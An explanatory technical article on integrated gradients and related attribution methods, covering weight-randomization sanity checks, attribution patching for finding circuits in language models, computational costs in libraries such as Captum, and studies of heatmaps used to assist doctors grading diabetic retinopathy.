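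A baseline that suppresses the grey floor in rendered scenes improves the score because the floor carries no information. In a photograph, however, the background is often informative, and suppressing it could hide something the network uses. Tests with planted watermarks have a similar limitation, since a method that finds a sharp local cue may still miss a texture or a habitat spread over the whole picture.

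### Paragraphs with an irrelevant half

Pramanik and colleagues applied the idea to language models with 2,000 two-part paragraphs. The first part comes from a story, and the second is a science passage that answers a question placed at the end. Two AI systems marked the words that support the answer, and only words marked by both count. A method's score is its attribution on those words minus its attribution on the story, after scaling the total to 1. Integrated gradients scored between −0.28 and −0.41 on four models. The comparison doesn't include the plain gradient.

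These scores are weak evidence against integrated gradients. A map that gives every word the same weight can also score below zero, because the story has more words than the marked evidence. If the evidence makes up 5% of a paragraph and the story 45%, such a map scores −0.40. The best method, Pramanik and colleagues' own, scored as high as 5.10, although non-negative attributions that add up to 1 can't score above 1. The right answer isn't fully known either. In their example, the question is where photosynthesis mainly takes place, and a language model could answer "leaves" from its training without using the passage.

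### Replacing the weights with random numbers

A trained network and a network with random weights compute very different functions, so a map that explains the trained one should change when random numbers replace its weights. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this on an Inception-v3 image classifier and on smaller networks for digits and clothing. They replaced the weights layer by layer from the output towards the input, recomputing the maps at each stage. In a second version, they randomized one layer at a time and left the others as trained.

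When Adebayo and colleagues randomized the network's layers, the plain gradient's map changed clearly. Guided backpropagation gave almost the same map however many layers were random. Integrated gradients and gradient times input fell in between, and a person could still make out the bird in their maps after several blocks of layers were random.

The researchers compared maps by rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps put the pixels in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. The results depended on whether they kept the signs of the values in the maps. The maps from integrated gradients stayed similar to the original when the researchers used absolute values, but with signs the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomized the top layers. On Inception-v3, the signed curves for integrated gradients, gradient times input and the plain gradient coincided.

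The bird stays visible because the method multiplies the gradients by the input. In a linear model with a black baseline, the integrated gradients are xᵢwᵢ. If the weights are random, the result is a noisy copy of the picture, whereas the plain gradient is pure noise. Averaging over the path doesn't contribute to this effect. Adebayo and colleagues didn't test averaged interior gradients without the multiplication. That test would show whether averaging alone preserves any structure.

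Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels until training accuracy exceeded 95%. Such a network has memorised its examples and learned nothing general about digits. The plain gradient again changed substantially. Many signs flipped in the maps from integrated gradients, but the shape of the digit remained. The researchers warn that an analyst could mistake such a map for a legitimate explanation.

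The architecture can produce some structure even without the multiplication. Suppose a network slides a single three-by-three filter over an image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. The slope for a pixel depends only on which of the nine surrounding ReLUs are on. In a uniform region, the same ReLUs are on around every pixel, so the slopes are equal, but the pattern changes at an edge. The gradient map therefore shows edges even if the filter is random. Similarly, according to *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, the SmoothGrad map in this experiment becomes a noisy edge detector rather than complete noise.

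### The reply about signs and black pixels

The dispute over integrated gradients began with an earlier workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), which reported that random and trained networks produce similar explanations, both visually and quantitatively. Sundararajan and Taly (2018) replied in *A Note about* and attributed the similarity to two choices in the analysis. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* came after the reply and reports correlations both with and without signs.

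One of the choices was to include black pixels. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical image from the digit dataset are black, and with a black baseline their attributions are zero for any network. Two unrelated maps then agree on all these pixels. If a share k of the pixels is zero in both maps and the other absolute values are unrelated, the rank correlation for a large image is approximately

3k / (3k + (1 − k)²)

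The correlation is 0.86 when half the pixels are zero and 0.98 when 80% are. We can therefore learn almost nothing about the network from a correlation close to 1.

When Sundararajan and Taly counted only the non-black pixels, the correlation fell to about 0.4 once the output layer was random. To explain the remaining correlation, they multiplied each digit by two unrelated random vectors and compared the absolute values of the two products. The average correlation was 0.424, so multiplying by the same input is enough to account for what remained.

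The other choice was to take absolute values. When the signs were kept, the correlation fell to zero even with black pixels included. Sundararajan and Taly also note that the attributions of a randomized network add up to nearly zero, because its score for the original label is much lower. Rescaling every map to the same brightness hides this change.

Both sides agree that the signed attributions change with the weights while the outline of the object can persist. The reply largely answers the objection for someone who uses the signed numbers, but the objection still holds for someone who looks at a map of absolute values. The 2016 maps of integrated gradients showed absolute values. Sundararajan and Taly examined one method on 50 digit images, and say they don't show that attribution methods are trustworthy.

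Passing the randomization check is only a minimum requirement. A method that turns the plain-gradient map upside down passes, because its map changes whenever the gradient does, but it marks the wrong pixels. Failing the check is more informative, though the results for guided backpropagation are hard to reconcile. Its maps were insensitive to the random weights, yet in the benchmark of rendered objects it put 58% of its total on the right object, against 49% for the plain gradient. Arras and colleagues suspect that randomization departs too far from the actual prediction to compare methods precisely. The two tests also used different networks, so guided backpropagation may depend on the upper layers in one and hardly at all in the other.

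### Replacing one activation inside a language model

Researchers can measure the effect of a component inside a language model by changing the numbers, called activations, that it passes to other components. In activation patching, they run the model on one prompt, replace a single activation with its value on another prompt, let the rest of the model run as usual, and record the change in output. For example, the first prompt might be "The keys on the table", the second might be "The key on the table", and the output might be the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". If patching an activation lowers this difference, the activation carried information that favoured the plural.

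Patching requires a separate run for every activation, and a large model has very many components and even more connections between them. A single gradient gives a cheap estimate. Let a be the activation on the original prompt, b its value on the other prompt, and L(z) the output when the activation is z. The estimate is

L(b) − L(a) ≈ (b − a) · L′(a)

where L′(a) is the slope at the original activation. One backward pass computes the slopes for all activations. Researchers call this attribution patching, or edge attribution patching (EAP) when they apply it to connections. Apart from the sign, it is gradient times input with b as the baseline in place of zero.

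The slope can be misleading for the same reason as the plain gradient of an image. Suppose

L(z) = 3 − ReLU(3 − 3z)

with a = 4 and b = 0. The output is 3 at the original activation and 0 after patching, so the true effect is −3. At z = 4 the ReLU is off and the slope is 0, so the estimate is 0. The single gradient misses the whole effect.

Averaging the slope between a and b corrects this. The slope is 3 when z is below 1, which is a quarter of the range from 0 to 4, and 0 elsewhere, so the average is 0.75. Multiplying by b − a = −4 gives −3. If only this activation changes, the result is always exact with enough steps, by the same argument that proves completeness.

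But moving one activation at a time takes several gradients to estimate what a single patched run would measure exactly. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) introduced EAP-IG, which moves all the activations together by changing the word embeddings in steps from one prompt's values to the other's. It uses the gradients at each step for all the connections at once. Because the path starts and ends at real prompts, it also avoids the jump that normalization layers cause near an all-zero baseline. But the estimate for a single connection is no longer guaranteed to equal the effect of patching it.

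Moving all the activations together can even make the estimate worse. One example is the output 1 − ReLU(1 − u − v), where the activations u and v are both 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the other. As with deletion, patching either one alone has no effect, so the slope of 0 at the original prompt gives the right answer. When both activations shrink together, each has a slope of 1 over the second half of the path, and the averaged estimate is −0.5 for each.

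| Example | Patching one activation | Single gradient | Average, one activation moves | Average, all move together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One saturated activation | −3 | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Two redundant activations | 0 for each | 0 for each | 0 for each | −0.5 for each |

The right answer in the second row is debatable. Patching both activations lowers the output by 1, and only the last column shows this, so disagreement with activation patching isn't always an error.

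### Finding circuits

Researchers use these estimates mainly to find circuits, small sets of connections that can perform a task without the rest of the model. To test a circuit, they patch everything outside it with values from the other prompt and measure how much of the model's performance remains. A circuit that preserves all of the performance has a faithfulness of 100%.

"Have Faith in Faithfulness" compares circuits for subject-verb agreement, the task with "keys" and "are". At around 250 connections, the circuit from single gradients had poor faithfulness, while those from EAP-IG and from actual patching did well. This result favours averaging, and it comes from testing many connections together rather than patching them one by one.

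Surprisingly, at that size the circuit from single gradients overlapped more with the patching circuit than the EAP-IG circuit did. Overlap can be high even if the circuit is useless. If information passes through a chain of ten connections and a circuit contains nine of them, it has 90% of the right connections but transmits nothing. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* gives examples from two tasks for which researchers had already found circuits by hand. For completing a sentence with the right person's name, the smallest single-gradient circuit that contained at least 90% of the hand-found components had a faithfulness of 0%. For completing a date range with a later year, the figure was 51%.

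*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) introduces the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which covers four tasks and five models. One part scores methods for locating circuits. Gradient-based attribution and methods that learn by optimization which connections to keep did best on that part. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) names EAP and the version of EAP-IG that interpolates inputs as the benchmark's two best attribution methods. EAP ranked near the top using a single gradient, which suggests that the failure on subject-verb agreement is not typical of every task.

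The same paper uses the benchmark to test a remedy that leaves the number of gradients unchanged. The remedy modifies how gradients pass backwards through the model's nonlinear parts, and it can replace the ordinary gradient in either EAP or EAP-IG. The paper also points out that EAP-IG with one step is not equivalent to EAP, which can mislead comparisons of the two as the number of steps increases. EAP takes its gradient at the original prompt, but one-step EAP-IG takes it at the other prompt. In the saturated example above, EAP gives an estimate of 0 and one-step EAP-IG gives −12, while the true effect is −3.

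*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction, which uses the curvature of the output as well as its slope. This helps where the slope is changing, but in the saturated example the curvature at the original activation is also zero, so a correction computed only at that point would add nothing.

Each of these measurements applies to a particular pair of prompts. If the other prompt in the saturated example had set the activation to 2 instead of 0, patching would have left the output at 3, and the single gradient's estimate of 0 would have been correct. Whether single gradients look adequate on a benchmark can therefore depend on how much its prompts differ. An activation with no effect for one pair may also matter for another, so agreement with patching on the benchmark's prompts doesn't guarantee agreement on the prompts a user cares about.

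## What it takes to run, and what users have found

Interior gradients are nearly as easy to code as the plain gradient. Sundararajan and colleagues claimed in 2016 that a programmer can compute them "just as easily as" the plain gradient, but running the code usually takes 20 to 300 times as much computation, and the user has to make some choices that the plain gradient doesn't require.

### Writing the code

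Interior gradients need only a loop around the gradient function that every deep-learning library provides. DeepLift and layer-wise relevance propagation take more work, because the programmer has to record the outputs of the network's internal units and write a special backward rule for each kind of unit. Sundararajan and colleagues call ease of implementation the main advantage of their method over these two. For the same reason, they compare it only with the plain gradient, so the 2016 experiments don't show whether either method would have produced better attributions.

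Libraries now handle most of this work. Captum includes both integrated gradients and DeepLift, and each takes a few lines to call. But DeepLift still restricts how the network is written. According to Captum's FAQ, DeepLift and guided backpropagation rely on hooks, pieces of code that intercept the gradient during the backward pass. Hooks attach to modules, so each ReLU has to be a separate module rather than a function call. With DeepLift, the network also shouldn't use the same module twice. Captum's source code now contains DeepLift rules for function calls as well, so part of this warning may be out of date.

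Captum's *DeepLift* page adds that the method supports only a limited number of nonlinear functions and has trouble with PyTorch's built-in LSTMs, because Captum can't access their internals. Integrated gradients don't have this problem, and Sundararajan and colleagues applied them to an LSTM without special treatment.

The same page describes DeepLift's attributions as comparable in quality to those of integrated gradients, and recommends DeepLift for large datasets because it is much faster. DeepLift runs the input and the baseline through the network together, only once. However, it can give different attributions for two networks that compute the same function.

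### What fifty steps cost

The plain gradient takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, and integrated gradients take one of each per step. Sundararajan and colleagues (2017) report that 20 to 300 steps are usually enough to approximate the integral to within 5%, though their translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They advise developers to check that the attributions add up to approximately the difference between the network's output at the input and at the baseline, and to add steps if the gap is too large. Captum and Seldon both default to 50 steps.

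At 50 steps, one 224 by 224 photograph becomes 50 images. If a forward and backward pass together take 10 milliseconds, the photograph takes half a second, which hardly matters to someone who wants one map. For 10,000 photographs, the plain gradient takes under two minutes, while integrated gradients take 83 minutes at 50 steps and 28 hours at 1,000.

Processing the scaled images in a batch is faster because a graphics processor can work on many at once, but it doesn't reduce the amount of computation and it uses more memory. Captum's code puts all the scaled images into one batch unless the user sets a limit. The images take little memory, about 30 megabytes for 50 of them at four bytes per value. Back-propagation takes more, because it needs the outputs of the network's layers for every image in the batch. If these outputs take 100 megabytes per image, 50 steps need 5 gigabytes, and explaining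 16 photographs together at 50 steps each needs 80 gigabytes. Captum's *Algorithm Comparison Matrix* lists memory use as proportional to steps times examples times features.

In *Gradient memory Issue*, a thread on the PyTorch forum, a user with a 16-gigabyte processor ran out of memory in this way. Turning off gradient tracking in the surrounding code didn't help. Another user pointed to the setting that limits the batch size, which makes Captum process the steps in groups and add up the results. The attributions are the same apart from rounding. A group can be as small as one scaled image per example, so memory use can fall to about the level of the plain gradient, but the groups must run one after another.

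If the user explains a logit of a ReLU network without bias terms, and the baseline is zero, one gradient is enough.

### Where to put the steps

A better rule for adding up the gradients can reduce the error without adding steps. Captum offers Gauss-Legendre quadrature and four kinds of Riemann sum. Gauss-Legendre, the default in both Captum and Seldon, spaces its points more closely near the two ends of the path and weights them unequally. With m points, it is exact if the slope along the path is a polynomial in α of degree up to 2m − 1. Xplique, a library for Keras models, uses the trapezoidal rule, which averages the gradients at the two ends of each interval.

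These rules lose some of their advantage in a ReLU network because its slope jumps, but they can still help. For the two-feature network F = 1 − ReLU(1 − 2x₁ − x₂) at (1, 1), the exact total is 1.

| Rule | Gradients computed | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Right endpoints, five steps | 5 | 0.60 |
| Trapezoidal, five steps | 6 | 0.90 |
| Gauss-Legendre, five points | 5 | 1.07 |

Gauss-Legendre is also a sensible default for transformers, because their normalization layers can make much of the change in output occur in the first few hundredths of a path that starts at zero. With 50 points, Gauss-Legendre places four below α = 0.02, while the first of 50 evenly spaced right endpoints is at 0.02.

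All these rules fix their points before running the network. The adaptive placement of Walker and colleagues first needs trial runs to find where the logit rises. Based on a test with ten images, they recommend as many trial runs as gradient computations. If a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward one, the trial runs add about a third to the running time. The extra time is well worth it for their own variant, Integrated Decision Gradients, where 50 adaptive steps can replace 600 even ones. Ordinary integrated gradients benefit less: in an insertion test, adaptive placement raised their score from 0.513 to 0.532, while the variant's score rose from 0.546 to 0.586. Captum's public function has no adaptive option, so users have to write their own loop to get one.

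### Language models

The amount of computation grows quickly for models that generate text, because each generated token (a word or part of a word) is a separate prediction. Captum's *LLM Attribution Classes* include one that computes attributions for the log probability of each generated token and of the whole reply. For a reply of 100 tokens, attributing every token separately at 50 steps takes 5,000 backward passes, compared with 100 for the plain gradient. Attributing only the whole reply takes 50, because its log probability is the sum of those of its tokens, so one backward pass per step covers them all. However, the result no longer shows which word of the prompt influenced which word of the reply.

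Memory is also a constraint. Captum's tutorial *Llama2 LLM Attribution* applies the method to a chat model with 7 billion parameters. At two bytes each, the parameters alone take 14 gigabytes, which leaves only 2 gigabytes for everything else on a processor like the forum user's. The tutorial loads a library that stores parameters in fewer bits.

Researchers use very different numbers of steps for language models. Zhang and colleagues used five for GPT-2, while XU-RS's settings total 73,216 points for one prompt across its 128 sets of reference embeddings. A claim about how much compute integrated gradients takes for language models therefore means little unless it gives the number of steps and baselines.

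### Settings left to the user

A user of the plain gradient has to choose which output to explain and how to display the result. With integrated gradients, the user also has to choose the number of steps and the baseline. Captum defaults to 50 steps and a baseline of zero, so a user can get a map without noticing these choices. The completeness check can detect too few steps, but not a bad baseline.

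Xplique recommends explaining the logits, the outputs of the layer before the softmax, whereas Sundararajan and colleagues explained softmax scores. Suppose a feature adds 5 to the logit of every class. Its attribution is 5 if the user explains one logit and 0 if the user explains the softmax score, because the softmax depends only on differences between logits. The zero is more useful to someone who asks why the network predicted "cat" rather than "dog". But when a softmax score is close to 1, large changes in the logits can barely affect it, so neither output suits every question.

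The way attributions are displayed can change what people conclude from them. In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues explained a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, eye damage caused by diabetes, from photographs of the retina. They summed each pixel's signed attributions over the three colour channels, then drew positive totals in green and negative totals in red on a grey copy of the photograph. The marked pixels fell on lesions, with red in the interior and green around the edge. A map of absolute values would have shown the lesions as bright but hidden this difference between interior and edge.

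They concluded that the network focuses on the boundary of the lesion, but there is another possible explanation for the signs of the attributions. With a black baseline, a colour value's attribution has the same sign as its average slope, so red in the interior means that, on average, brightening it lowers the score. Some lesions, such as haemorrhages, are dark, and a network that recognises them by their darkness could produce the same red interior. Repeating the calculation with a lighter baseline would help distinguish the two explanations.

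### What attributions have revealed about networks

The clearest discovery was a limitation in another version of the network that predicts the activity of molecules. Sundararajan and colleagues noticed that five carbon atoms in one molecule all had an attribution of 0.0043, although their surroundings differed. For example, one was bonded to an oxygen atom and another was not. They examined the architecture and found only one convolution layer, the kind of layer that combines information about an atom with information about its neighbours. With only one such layer, the network couldn't distinguish these atoms, so any two atoms of the same type with the same number of bonds of each type contributed identically.

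The network still predicted well, perhaps because an atom's type and bonds already indicate most of what surrounds it, so an accuracy score would not have shown the problem. The plain gradient might have, because if swapping two atoms doesn't change the output, atoms with equal features also have equal gradients. Sundararajan and colleagues don't report the plain gradients for this molecule, so the case is better evidence for looking at attributions in general than for averaging gradients over a path.

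They also used attributions to examine photographs that GoogLeNet had misclassified, where the correct label was not in its top five. For each photograph, they made one map for the network's label and one for the correct label. The first of their two example photographs contained an object for each label, and each map marked the matching object. They suspected that the network recognised both objects but ranked the labels badly. In the second, the network had labelled a cricket "mantis", and the two maps were nearly the same. They suspected a fault in how the network recognises a mantis.

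Both suspicions are based only on the maps. Covering one of the two objects in the first photograph and rerunning the network would have tested the first suspicion. The second is weaker, because integrated gradients multiply by the same photograph for both labels, and that alone makes the maps look alike.

In the language-model example, integrated gradients gave "more" most of the credit for the prediction of "than", while the plain gradient gave it almost none. English speakers will agree with the first result. Sundararajan and colleagues don't explain how they combined the plain gradients for a word's coordinates into one number. If they summed the gradients without multiplying by the embedding, the comparison mixes the effects of averaging and multiplying. Replacing "more" with another word would show directly how much the prediction of "than" depends on it.

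In 2017, the researchers used attributions to look for rules in a network that classifies questions by the type of answer they need, such as a number, a date, or yes or no. Most of the words the attributions highlighted matched rules people already write by hand, such as "how many" for a number. The attributions also suggested a new rule, that "total number" signals a numeric answer, and an undesirable one, that the name "charles" signals a yes-or-no question. A developer could test this by trying other names in the question where it appeared, "did charles oakley play more minutes than robert parish?"

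In the carbon and "charles" cases, the attributions were useful because they looked wrong. A researcher who judges methods by whether their maps look sensible could reject a method for exposing such faults. Sundararajan and colleagues relied partly on this kind of judgement in 2016. They spent a lot of time looking at maps from various networks, including some used in products, and thought their method was mostly better than the plain gradient. They acknowledged that this was subjective but called it "ultimately the measure of the utility of the approach", because debugging involves a person.

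They also showed attributions for 100 active molecules to a few chemists, who immediately recognised familiar groups of atoms, such as aromatic rings. This shows that chemists could read the attributions. Testing whether the attributions help would require comparing how well chemists do a task with and without them.

### Heatmaps for eye doctors

Sayres, Taly and colleagues (2019), in *Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading*, tested how a network's predictions and integrated gradients affected doctors' grading of diabetic retinopathy. Taly is one of the inventors of integrated gradients. Ten ophthalmologists graded the severity of the disease in 1,796 photographs of the retina without help, with a chart of the network's predicted grades, or with the chart and a heatmap of integrated gradients. The researchers compared the doctors' grades with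 a reference standard agreed by experts.

The last row of the table comes from an abstract by Taly, Joseph and colleagues (2019), which covers nine doctors and 1,804 photographs and appears to describe an earlier version of the analysis. Sensitivity is the share of patients with moderate or worse disease whom the doctors identified, and specificity is the share of the other patients whom they correctly cleared.

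| Measure | No help | Grades | Grades and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 79.4% | 87.5% | 88.7% |
| Specificity | 96.6% | 96.1% | 95.5% |
| Exact grade, patients with disease | 47.5% | 56.9% | 61.5% |

Most of the improvement came from the predicted grades, which require no attribution. Adding the heatmap raised sensitivity by 1.2 percentage points and lowered specificity by 0.6 points, both small differences compared with the uncertainty. Sayres and colleagues conclude that for most cases the heatmap with grades was only as effective as the grades alone.

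When doctors saw both grades and heatmaps, their accuracy rose for patients with retinopathy but fell for those without it (P = 0.006). This matters for screening, where most patients are healthy. Ophthalmology Times' *Image-reading accuracy Increases with deep-learning DR algorithms* (2019) reports that 70% of the photographs in the study showed no retinopathy, so at most 30% can have shown moderate or worse disease. Taking the figures in the table at face value, adding heatmaps to the grades for 1,000 such patients would lead doctors to find at most about four more cases and raise at least about four more false alarms.

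A likely reason for the harm is that a heatmap marks something even in a healthy eye. If the software rescales each map to its own brightest pixel, faint attributions can look as alarming as strong ones. *Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using artificial intelligence* describes a later system with precautions against this. The system computes integrated gradients, using 20 steps, only when it predicts disease, then groups the marked pixels into clusters and draws circles around them. Most healthy patients' photographs therefore get no misleading marks, but those that the network wrongly classifies as diseased still do.

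Taly and colleagues also found that heatmaps added a benefit beyond the grades when there was some disease and the network was uncertain, when the photograph was poor, and when advanced disease came with signs that doctors often missed, such as scars from laser treatment. Showing heatmaps only in such cases might keep much of the benefit, but this would need testing on new patients, and nobody knows in advance which patients have the disease.

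The doctors' confidence rose when they received grades and again when they received heatmaps. Since heatmaps didn't improve most decisions, and accuracy fell for healthy patients, the added confidence isn't evidence that the maps helped. Nale (2018), reporting on a conference presentation of the study, says the assistance added 10 to 30 seconds per photograph, or roughly three to eight hours per 1,000. Grading became faster during the experiment, most sharply with heatmaps, so practice may remove some of the added time.

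No group in the study saw plain-gradient maps, so the study doesn't measure what the extra gradients contributed. It also had no group that saw uninformative maps, such as a heatmap from another patient's eye, so some of the benefit could come from doctors looking longer at any marked photograph.

*An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy* describes another three-way comparison. Six ophthalmologists worked alone, with a network's prediction and confidence, or with both of those plus up to 12 boxes around the evidence. The boxes came from a network designed to be interpretable, not from gradients. The researchers warned the doctors that some boxes might contain healthy tissue, and a similar warning would suit heatmaps. Three of the six doctors helped write the study, so they knew more about the network than an ordinary user would.
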